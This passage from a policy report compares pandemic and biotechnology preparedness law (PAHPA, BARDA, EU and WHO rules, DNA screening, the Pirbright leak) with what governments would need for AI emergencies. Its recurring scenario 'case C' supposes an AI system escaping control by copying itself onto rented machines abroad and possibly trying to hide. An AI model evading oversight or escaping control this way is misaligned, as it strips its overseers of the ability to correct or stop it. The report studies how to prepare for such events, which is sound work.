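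Adding more raters would not remove some of the method's limits. The method weights every scenario equally, so the mix of scenarios in the library stands in for a probability estimate, much as the 12 terrorism scenarios did. It identifies what a government should be able to do, but not what any particular government can do now or when it should start spending. Having several experts complete all the ratings would also take thousands of separate judgements.

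Even so, the pilot supports two steps that need few resources and do not depend on its numbers. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking whether the government already has working contacts with AI developers, their suppliers and allied regulators. They cite research by the British policy institute Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, although they could have done so beforehand.

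### Plans written for AI emergencies

Proposals for AI-specific emergency plans came before any government had made much progress on them. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Their assessment is now mainly useful as history because it predates the present administration and its AI policy, but the first scenario is close to case C and the third to case A.

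Two proposals from late 2025 are narrower. In September, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*. In October, RAND argued for planning a response to a loss of control and outlined how to start. Mengesha and colleagues say that these two proposals and the work by Wasil's team each treat one kind of threat in depth and ignore the rest. That seems unfair to Wasil's team, which covered three kinds, but writing AI plans one at a time does have a weakness. For example, a loss-of-control plan might assume that the developer will cooperate, which would make it useless if the developer's own managers had stolen the system.

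*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government prepare contingency plans for AI risk scenarios so that it can change policy quickly if one occurs. It also recommends regular tabletop exercises with companies and non-profits, a procedure for learning lessons after incidents, and involving AI companies when the federal cybersecurity agency's response playbooks are updated. Much of its case is aimed at readers who distrust regulation. It argues that safeguards take time to develop, so waiting for full evidence could leave the country exposed, and that a disaster could turn the public against AI as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

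This is a good argument for planning, which costs little and restricts nobody. The argument is harder to make when a plan depends on information that only companies hold, because officials who learn of case C from a newspaper can do little with even a well-rehearsed plan. Egan and colleagues doubt that companies will keep sharing information voluntarily as doing so becomes more costly, and they want officials to have a plan ready for making it compulsory.

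The US government has held at least two exercises on AI incidents. In June 2024 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought more than 50 specialists from government and industry together for a tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, followed by a second that September. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. The exercises dealt with AI mainly as a cybersecurity problem. They would help somewhat in case B, where defenders need to exchange technical details quickly, but sharing information about an attack doesn't test who can order an escaped system to be shut down.

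### Whether exercises change anything

Britain held Exercise Cygnus in October 2016. Over three days, more than 950 people from government, the health service and local bodies rehearsed their response to the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic, and identified 22 lessons. By June 2020, several months into Covid-19, the government had completed work on eight of them. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the rest.

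The work that followed Cygnus included a draft bill on pandemic influenza, which officials used as a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. A draft bill is inexpensive, stays usable and can be adapted to another disease. The government made less progress on lessons that needed money or continuing effort, such as extra capacity in social care. Because the exercise assumed influenza, it gave people little reason to question whether Britain was planning for the right disease.

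Federal agencies and 12 states took part in the American exercise Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In its scenario, an influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and difficulty in getting supplies. Both problems recurred within months, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and critics often cite the exercise as a warning that the government ignored. The government could perhaps have settled who was in charge, but no government could have rebuilt its stockpiles between October and the following spring, so the episode is weak evidence that exercises are useless.

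Exercise Pegasus, which the Cabinet Office calls the largest pandemic exercise in British history, had three main days and involved ministries, the devolved governments, local forums, businesses and charities. Its first findings fed into a Pandemic Preparedness Strategy published in March 2026, and the government also used the exercise to test a tool for estimating how many people a disaster would hit especially hard. A full report was due in winter 2026. Using the findings in a strategy so quickly is an improvement on Cygnus, but the strategy runs to 2030 and can still lose its staff and money to the next crisis, as the Cygnus work did.

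Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both revealed weaknesses, but nobody had a deadline and a budget for fixing them. China's requirement to revise plans after exercises addresses part of this problem, but an agency can revise a plan without buying any masks. A stronger duty would require the responsible minister to publish each finding, the date for acting on it and the reason for any delay.

An exercise on case C could be small. On an unannounced weekday, officials could tell a duty officer that a developer had found copies of its system on rented machines in three countries, then time how long it took to reach someone with authority to act. Even a poor result would be useful, since fixes such as keeping a list of telephone numbers or agreeing on a lead agency cost far less than a vaccine stockpile. Britain's next large national exercise, planned for 2027, is about defending the country during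 international hostilities. The Cabinet Office's outline describes hundreds of officials, local responders and ministers taking part, but does not mention an AI emergency.

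## Pandemic preparedness law: standing capacity, money and expiry dates

US pandemic law pays in advance for a federal agency, a medical stockpile, vaccine contracts and grants to state health departments. This is meant to avoid the problem seen in Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, where officials found gaps but lacked the time, staff or money to close them. US pandemic law is probably the most developed preparedness law anywhere, so its recent troubles matter to anyone who would copy it for AI.

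### The American system

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a bioterrorism preparedness law in 2002. In 2004 it passed the Project BioShield Act, which helps the government buy vaccines and drugs for defense against weapons. Hurricane Katrina exposed more weaknesses, and the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 (PAHPA) brought many of the reforms together. Congress renewed PAHPA in 2013 and 2019 (Murphy 2026, *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*).

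PAHPA created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response in the health department. The Assistant Secretary's agency is now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). According to ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), federal medical teams were trained and ready on September 11, but some had no clear instructions and waited at staging areas that did not match the need.

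The health secretary must also send Congress a National Health Security Strategy every four years, with a plan for carrying it out. The present cycle started in 2018, so a strategy is due in 2026. A four-year cycle suits AI better than the ten-year cycle in the law on global catastrophic risk. Officials could cover AI-designed pathogens in the strategy without new legislation.

ASPR keeps coordinators in each region who get to know hospitals and local officials before a disaster. ASPR's *A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026) describes their work after Typhoon Sinlaku hit the Northern Mariana Islands earlier that year. One of Saipan's two dialysis centres flooded, and patients with kidney failure are in danger after five days without treatment. The coordinators helped the public hospital company take in the patients. When the company's power failed, they helped it get one of the few generators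 on the island, and no patient died. ASPR published this account the month a bill to renew PAHPA reached Congress, so it had a reason to pick a success. Still, a blackout lasting weeks (case B) would put dialysis patients across a whole region at the same risk, and they would need this kind of help.

Most of the people who would give out vaccines work for states, cities and hospitals. The federal government generally cannot order states to run its programmes, so it pays them and attaches conditions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a grant programme for health departments, and ASPR runs one for hospitals. The 2019 renewal bill kept the two separate and reserved part of the hospital money for regional emergency systems, according to the American Hospital Association's *House passes legislation to reauthorize preparedness programs* (2019).

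States that take the CDC grant must have response plans, and the federal government can withhold money from those that fall short. A later Senate bill would have required states to consider "all pandemic threats" in these plans, according to the Senate HELP Committee's summary, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*. That would guard against planning only for influenza, as Britain did. A similar condition could make states plan for a long AI-caused blackout, provided Congress gave them a grant large enough to be worth keeping.

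### From an appropriation to a vaccine

US law separates permission to run a programme from permission to spend money on it. An authorisation sets up the programme and often states how much Congress may give it. An appropriation, which Congress normally passes each year, lets the agency spend. A dollar for a vaccine against a possible bioweapon would travel roughly as follows:

1. Congress authorises work on medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and tests for use in an emergency.
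2. Congress appropriates the dollar.
3. Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies judge what attackers might use, while health experts consider where new pathogens could emerge. A committee of agencies uses their advice to choose priority threats.
4. The National Institutes of Health pays for basic research on a priority threat.
5. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which PAHPA created, helps a company pay for trials and for working out how to manufacture the vaccine.
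6. The government contracts to buy doses. Under Project BioShield it can make this commitment before regulators have approved the vaccine.
7. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the vaccine or allows its use in an emergency.
8. The Strategic National Stockpile stores the doses and ships them to states, where health workers vaccinate people.

The committee in step 3 is the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise. The health department set it up in 2006 without a specific statute, and Congress wrote it into law in 2019. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) points out that no single agency can take a product from start to finish. That is a reason to have a committee, but it also means the money can be held up at several points.

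Steps 5 and 6 exist because a company would rarely make such a vaccine for the ordinary market. Suppose, as an invented example, that development costs $400 million and has a 50% chance of success. The company would sell $2 billion of the vaccine if an attack happened while it was on sale, but the chance of an attack is only 10%. Its expected sales are 0.5 × 0.1 × $2 billion, or $100 million, which is less than the development cost, so it will not start. If the government promises to buy $1 billion of doses should the vaccine work, expected sales rise to 0.5 × $1 billion, or $500 million, which is enough to make the project worthwhile.

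A promise to buy does not help a company that runs out of money before it can deliver. In 2004 the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small firm, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, with most of the money due on delivery. VaxGen had trouble with the vaccine and missed deadlines, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006, the month PAHPA became law. BARDA's support during development is meant to keep companies going until they can deliver.

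The 2026 appropriations act became law on 3 February, according to Mondaq's *Congress Rallies To Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. Fleetwood's *Trump Finances the Next Pandemic with $5.5 Billion Tax Dollars*, a newsletter article hostile to the spending, quotes the act's figures: about $3.2 billion for countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, $913 million for preparedness at the CDC and $485 million for ASPR's operations. Of the total for these three accounts, about 70% goes to medical products, 20% to the CDC's work, which includes the state grants, and 10% to ASPR's operations. Medical products need large sums, but counties also need staff to give the vaccines.

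For case A, the weakest point may be the choice of priority threats. A group could use an AI model to design a pathogen that is not on the list, and the stockpile would then hold nothing made for it. The ability to develop and manufacture a new vaccine quickly would be more useful than stored doses of an old one. Congress funds some of this capacity. The 2026 act sets aside $308 million for pandemic influenza, and the government may use the money to build or renovate private factories that make influenza vaccines "and other biologics". Of that sum, $280 million stays available until spent, while most appropriations expire after a fixed period.

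### What lapsed in 2023

Core PAHPA authorities expired in 2023, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), yet ASPR still has a budget and sends out coordinators. The word "expired" covers several situations. The post of Assistant Secretary and the duty to write a strategy have no end date. Funding authorisations for many of the programmes ran out on 30 September 2023, but Congress can keep appropriating money after an authorisation lapses, as it did in February 2026.

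Some powers have their own end dates. One lets states reassign health workers whose salaries come from federal grants, so that a nurse hired for another programme can help in an outbreak. These powers expire unless Congress extends them, which it can do for a few months at a time in a stopgap spending law.

Even where funding continues, the lapse causes problems. Trahan's office says it has created uncertainty for health agencies, manufacturers and their suppliers. This is plausible, because a company deciding whether to run a vaccine factory for ten years can infer little about future funding from a one-year appropriation. Because Congress normally revises the law's duties when it renews them, the lapse has also left the law much as it was in 2019, before Covid-19 and before chatbots could answer questions about virology.

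Murphy blames the slow progress partly on the size of the bill, which covers many programmes. By mid-February 2026, hospitals (AHA, 2026) and microbiologists (ASM, 2026) had replied to a request for comments from Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican. The two introduced their renewal bill nine months later, on 24 November. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill might survive the change because it has a sponsor from each party, but the new committees will have other priorities.

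Expiry dates force legislators to look again at a law that may no longer fit. That is attractive for AI, because a rule based on the computing power of today's models could be obsolete within a few years. The American experience suggests putting expiry dates on such technical details and making the basic duty to prepare permanent, because otherwise a busy legislature can weaken the system by failing to vote on renewal.

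### Offices without staff

In 2022, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate the agencies. TIME counted 18 staff in January 2025, more than half of whom were about to leave with the Biden administration. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a lower peak of 15, in 2024. The office had no staff from mid-2025, after the remaining Biden staff left and Gerald Parker, the Trump administration's choice to lead it, resigned.

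In July 2026, President Trump's administration appointed Sara Brenner, a health official, to lead the office. She was its only official, though the National Security Council also had a biosecurity specialist. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody can run such an office "as an army of one". The White House replied that three of its councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. This may be true, and a president can reasonably prefer that arrangement. But NOTUS found that new guidelines on risky virus research were long overdue, which a former official blamed on turnover among the people working on them.

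On 30 November the administration also named Brenner acting head of the FDA (CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*). Her predecessor's resignation was due to take effect on 4 December, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*. Neither that report nor CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* names anyone to replace her at the pandemic office. If she keeps both jobs, the office will be staffed by one person working there part-time.

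ASPR is in better shape, but it too seems to lack a confirmed leader. The White House announced Sean Kaufman as its nominee for Assistant Secretary in April, according to *(More) Recent Shifts in HHS Leadership* (2026), a bulletin from the association of state health officials (ASTHO). In October, ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) still called him the principal deputy. The same notice invited applications for the 13-member National Biodefense Science Board, which advises on new developments in biology and genetic engineering. The board could advise on AI-designed pathogens if the health secretary appointed members who understood them.

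A preparedness programme therefore needs a legal basis, money and people, and having one does not guarantee the others. The White House office had a legal basis but no staff for a year. The Public Health Emergency Fund, which lets the health secretary spend quickly in an emergency, has existed since 1983, but Congress has rarely put money in it. The CDC's wastewater surveillance, which looks for traces of disease in sewage, is running but lacks the formal authorisation that ASM wants Congress to give it, so a future administration could close it more easily.

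A new AI preparedness office could fail in the same ways. Staffing would probably be the hardest part, since the government would compete with AI companies for the same engineers. A statute could require the office to publish its budget and number of filled posts every quarter. Congress would then find out about an empty office within months instead of during an emergency, though the requirement would not force a president to hire anyone.

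### Health-emergency law in Europe and at the WHO

EU Regulation 2022/2371 on serious cross-border threats to health relies more on regular reporting than the American law does. It covers biological, chemical and environmental threats, and threats of unknown origin, so it would cover Case A before anyone knew that the disease was engineered, let alone that an AI model had helped. Governments must warn each other of serious threats through a shared alert system and may buy countermeasures jointly.

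The regulation also requires a preparedness plan for the EU and one for each country. Governments had to report on their planning by the end of 2023 and must do so every three years after that, so the second reports are due by 27 December 2026. The EU's disease agency then assesses national preparedness and recommends improvements, and a country that does not make them must explain why. These rules do not require countries to hire more epidemiologists, but they make neglect harder to hide. A similar system for AI emergencies could begin with a short report from each government naming its lead agency and its contacts at AI companies.

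The International Health Regulations, a treaty administered by the World Health Organization (WHO), bind nearly every country. The regulations define disease "irrespective of origin or source", so they cover an engineered outbreak. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event could become an international emergency. It must also maintain basic capacities for detecting and responding to disease, although WHO cannot fine a government that neglects them. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and arrangements to help poorer countries find money. The United States rejected the amendments, and it left WHO in January 2026.

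The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 (WHO), but it is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, according to *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, a WHO statement reprinted by Africa Global Village. Sixty countries must then ratify it. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for WHO during a pandemic emergency and donate at least half of that.

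Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want to let users download genetic sequences anonymously. Nobody could then tell which company had used the data, so poorer countries could hand it over with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. In September, delegates were still discussing which pathogens and databases the annex should cover (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, they again promised to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

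The dispute over anonymous access is about vaccines, but such access also matters for case A. If a group fed sequences from the new system into an AI model, a register of users might help investigators identify the group. The benefit would be modest, because many pathogen sequences are already public. A treaty that made governments share dangerous AI models for study would raise similar questions about who gets access and what they owe in return.

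### Bills on AI and biological risk

In July 2023, U.S. Senators Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, proposed using the existing pandemic system to examine AI risks. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) would have required the Assistant Secretary to "conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" on threats from advances in AI or other emerging technology. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, the bill would have amended section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act, which sets out the Assistant Secretary's functions. The Assistant Secretary would have assessed whether people could use AI to develop novel pathogens, other biological threats or chemical weapons.

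One draft puts the duty under the heading "Regular assessment of emerging risks", but the heading itself does not set a timetable. Regular assessments would be much better than a single one, because a finding about 2023 models would be of little use in assessing 2026 models.

A companion bill, the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act, would have given the health department broader responsibilities (FedScoop). As its title suggests, it covered preparing a response as well as assessing the danger.

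Neither chamber acted on the assessment bill. The House version went to a health subcommittee on 21 July 2023 and stayed there (LegiScan), and the Senate version has no recorded action after its introduction (AIP). Both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The Senate health committee's 2023 bill to renew PAHPA included a similar idea. Under section 407, the health secretary would have hired the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI could threaten health security. AGORA's *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407 ("AI Threats to Health Security")* (2023) summarises the section and lists it as defunct. The study would have covered open-source models and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Academies would also have sent Congress a second report on what the government had done about their findings. Few preparedness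 duties include such a check, which might have helped after Cygnus.

Section 407 applied mainly to the government, so it would not have required AI companies to share their test results. The Assistant Secretary's department has far more expertise in viruses than in language models, and without those results it might have had to rely on published research. An assessment could still have been useful for deciding which vaccines to fund or which laboratory suppliers to warn, but it would have covered only biological and chemical risks from AI, not case B or case C.

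The Trahan–Dunn bill would be a natural place to revive the idea. Its sponsors say it covers natural disasters, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "other emerging health threats". That is wide enough to include an AI-designed pathogen, though it does not guarantee an assessment of AI. ASPR could also make one now, since nothing in PAHPA prevents it. The executive branch can act without a new statute, as it did in October 2023, when President Biden ordered Homeland Security to study the same risks. The department reported in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A statutory duty would have outlasted the change of president, although, as the empty pandemic office shows, the work could still have gone undone.

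### Which tools carry over to AI

In case A, the pandemic system can work much as its designers intended once people fall ill. The table compares the system's main tools with their nearest equivalents in the other two cases.

| Pandemic tool | Case B: AI-run blackout | Case C: escaped AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Monitoring of grid control systems | Cloud companies watching for copied models |
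| Surge staff | Extra repair crews and security specialists | Reserve of AI and cloud engineers |
| Advance contracts | Repairs, fuel and emergency power | Help with tracing and shutting down copies |
| Stockpile | Transformers and generators | Little that is obviously worth storing |
| Vaccine | Partial: security updates for known flaws | No clear counterpart |

Surveillance is, in principle, the pandemic measure that applies best to AI. Wastewater can reveal an infection before patients see a doctor, and a cloud company might notice a copied model before it does any harm. Sewers usually belong to public bodies, but the records of rented computers belong to companies and their customers, so a government would need a law or a contract to see them. It would also have to protect the privacy of innocent people.

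The National Disaster Medical System is a model for surge staffing. It enrols doctors and nurses who have ordinary jobs and become temporary federal workers in a disaster. A similar reserve of engineers would be fairly cheap, though many of the best candidates work for the companies the government might be investigating. The engineers would also need clear instructions when called up, or they could be left waiting like the medical teams of 2001.

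An equivalent of a vaccine would be much harder to develop for AI. One vaccine can protect millions of people against the same pathogen because human immune systems are broadly alike. Computers run many different kinds of software, and a security update usually fixes one flaw in one program. An AI attacker can look for another flaw as soon as the first is fixed. In case C, security updates may not help, because a copied system can rent computers without breaking into them.

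BARDA's way of funding products may be more useful for AI preparedness than the products themselves. Tools for tracing copied AI systems have few paying customers before the first serious escape, much as anthrax vaccines have few before an attack. A government could share the cost of developing these tools and promise to buy those that work, but it would first need a standard for judging whether they work. The FDA has decades of experience judging vaccines from trials, but no regulator has comparable experience with software for finding an AI system that may be trying to hide.

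## Biotechnology accident law: duties on those who create the hazard

Pandemic law mostly requires governments to prepare for a disease, whatever its source, while biotechnology law puts the first duties on the laboratories that could release one. A laboratory that modifies viruses must assess the risks, contain the organisms, plan for an escape and tell the authorities if one happens. AI developers also create a hazard on machines they control, so this is probably the closest existing model for regulating them, although it depends on facts about microbes that are not true of software.

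### Contained use in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work done behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. It counts viruses and cultured cells as micro-organisms. The directive binds national governments, whose laws bind the "user", the person or organisation responsible for the work.

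The user first assesses the original organism, the inserted genetic material and the resulting organism, then assigns the work to one of four classes, from class 1 (no or negligible risk) to class 4 (high risk). If the class is in doubt, the user must take the stricter precautions unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies weaker ones. Doubt therefore leads to more protection under this law, whereas it can keep a danger out of Britain's national risk assessment altogether.

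Each class has a matching level of containment. These are some of the minimum measures for laboratories:

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated laboratory suite | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entry through an airlock | No | No | Optional | Yes |
| Filtered air | No | No | Outgoing, with exceptions | Incoming and outgoing |
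| Killing organisms in waste water from sinks and showers | No | No | Optional | Yes |

The class also determines how much permission the user needs. Every user must notify the authority before using premises for the first time. Class 1 work can then go ahead. Class 2 work needs its own notification and, in premises new to work of that class, can start after 45 days if the authority has not objected. Classes 3 and 4 need written consent. The authority has 45 days to decide if the premises already have consent for work of that class and 90 days otherwise, not counting time spent waiting for information it has requested. The authority can also suspend or end work that turns out to be riskier than it seemed.

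If containment failed and this could seriously endanger people outside the facility or the environment, there must be an emergency plan before the work begins. The authority must ensure that bodies an accident could affect receive information about the plan without having to ask.

The directive defines an accident as a significant, unintended release that "could present an immediate or delayed hazard", so a release can count as an accident before anyone falls ill. The user must immediately report what happened, which organisms escaped and in what quantity, any information the authority needs to assess the effects, and the measures taken in response. The government must then alert any other member state that the accident could affect. It also sends an analysis to the European Commission, which keeps a register of accidents and their lessons. A similar definition for AI would cover case C as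 soon as the developer noticed the copies, without the doubt about serious damage that arises under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act.

### The industrial parallel

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), or Seveso III, applies the same approach to chemical plants. It is named after the Italian town where a factory accident released dioxin in 1976. Sites fall into a lower or an upper tier according to how much of each dangerous substance they hold, and the upper tier for chlorine starts at 25 tonnes.

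An operator cannot avoid the upper tier by keeping several toxic substances just below their limits, because the directive requires operators to divide the quantity of each substance by its upper-tier limit and add up the results. A total of 1 or more puts the site in the upper tier. The limits are 25 tonnes for chlorine and 100 tonnes for bromine, so a site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 50 tonnes of bromine is in the upper tier, with a total of 15/25 + 50/100 = 1.1.

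An upper-tier operator must write a safety report showing that it has a policy for preventing major accidents and a management system to carry it out. The burden of showing whether the plant is safe therefore falls on the operator rather than an inspector.

The directive also divides emergency planning between the operator and the authorities. The operator writes an internal plan for the site and gives the authorities the information they need to write an external plan for the surrounding area. The authorities must test the external plan at least every three years. This division makes sense because the operator understands the plant, while only the authorities can close roads or evacuate a school. A similar rule for AI would require developers to give emergency planners the information that developers now share largely by choice.

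### Lists and grants in the United States

American law relies more on lists and on conditions attached to federal money. The Federal Select Agent Program covers several dozen dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. A laboratory must register before it possesses one, whether or not it receives public money. It must also put its staff through security checks, keep security and incident plans, and report any theft, loss or release. Because the program relies on a list, it might not cover a pathogen newly designed by the group in case A.

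The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets containment levels for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material in its NIH Guidelines. An institution that receives NIH funding for such work must follow the guidelines in all its projects involving such material, including privately funded ones. A company without this funding can follow them voluntarily.

The federal government has also tried to control especially risky research through its grants. A new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated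 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven include helping the agent spread, resist treatment or infect new hosts. If a project only might have such a result, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers whose work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

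*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences. The new test can cover an organism that nobody has thought to list, but it requires more judgement. Two virologists could reasonably disagree about whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of making a virus spread more easily. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that infectious disease specialists also worry that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Legislators writing an AI law would face the same choice between a list of dangerous capabilities, which would go out of date, and a general test that developers and officials might interpret differently.

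The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it uses software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies once a funding proposal includes making the organism. The White House science office must convene a group to monitor advances that combine AI and biology, but this places no duty on AI developers.

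Case A therefore falls outside the policy both because the design work happens on a computer and because the group has no federal grant to lose. According to a footnote on the funding gap, stopping this research at every American organisation would take further legislation. The select-agent rules remain in force.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to make it, and ordering the genetic material may be the easiest way to get it. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. Many do so voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the executive of one such company, writes that a company may lose orders to competitors that skip these checks.

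On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stronger screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone using federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A group buying with its own money could still look for a supplier that does not screen.

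Two bills would cover more of the market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to customers in the United States. Auditors would place test orders at random, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. The House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Both bills were still pending in mid-November, and NTI is aiming for a combined version early in the next Congress.

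The bills have unusually broad support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for compulsory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This is a fairly easy position for the AI companies to take. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers.

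Screening also has technical and geographical limits. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the database, or split a design into parts that look harmless separately. The Senate bill would give suppliers a shared way to detect split orders. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, so an American rule alone would not cover many sellers. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt American rules to keep American customers.

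### China's single statute

China's Biosecurity Law, which the national legislature passed in October 2020 and amended slightly in 2024, combines subjects that other countries spread across many laws. It covers epidemics, laboratory safety, biotechnology research, genetic resources, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes and biological weapons. It sorts biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China may carry out high- and medium-risk work, and they must either get official approval or file a record of the work. Buyers of certain equipment and biological agents must register them, and private individuals may not own them.

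This last rule is relevant to Case A because it applies whether or not the buyer has a government grant. The law also sets up a national body to coordinate biosecurity work, which gives officials who deal with outbreaks and officials who supervise laboratories a common framework, though separate ministries still do most of the supervising. The law does not name AI, so its clearest duties in Case A would begin when the group started buying materials or working with organisms.

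The US Senate's gene-synthesis bill describes the opposite problem in the US, where authority over biological safety is "spread among multiple agencies". It would give the White House science office 90 days to list these powers, find the gaps and plan how to fix them. Merging laws does not guarantee a safer laboratory, but it can clarify who should have noticed a problem, which was far from clear in Britain in 2007.

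### The leak at Pirbright

In early August 2007, British officials found foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, on a farm in Surrey. The strain no longer circulated among animals, but two laboratories a few kilometres away at Pirbright were working with it, and the virus had escaped from that site. One laboratory belonged to the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, and the other to Merial, a vaccine company. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, notes that the institute's laboratories do essential research on diseases like this one and develop tests for them. This work made the site part of Britain's preparedness for foot-and-mouth disease.

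Investigators concluded that the virus had most likely escaped through the drains. Both laboratories treated their waste water, then sent it through underground pipes to a shared plant for final treatment. Some virus probably survived the first treatment. The pipes were old and damaged, so contaminated water leaked into the soil, and heavy rain that July may have contributed. Lorries from a building project then probably carried mud off the site and past the first farm. The disease reached eight farms in all.

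The institute ran the final treatment plant, but Merial was growing far more virus and sent its waste there too. Both had known for several years that the pipes needed work but had not agreed on who should pay. Defra, the government department responsible for farming, licensed and inspected the site and also paid for much of the institute's research, so it might have had to help fund any expensive repairs it ordered.

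Iain Anderson, who reviewed the outbreak for the government, called it "an avoidable event that should never have happened" and the laboratory "shabby and dilapidated" (Farmers Weekly, *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak*). The government accepted all 26 of his main recommendations (Farmers Weekly, *Government accepts foot-and-mouth criticism*). The main legal change had come in 2008, when a new order on animal pathogens moved inspection and enforcement from Defra to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, which did not fund the research.

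The European rules on genetically modified organisms would not have prevented this, because the virus was a natural strain. A British licensing order covered it and already called for the highest level of containment. The site had the required waste treatment plant, but the pipe leading to it leaked. Inspectors who check whether each safeguard exists can easily miss a fault in the connection between two of them, especially if two organisations share that connection.

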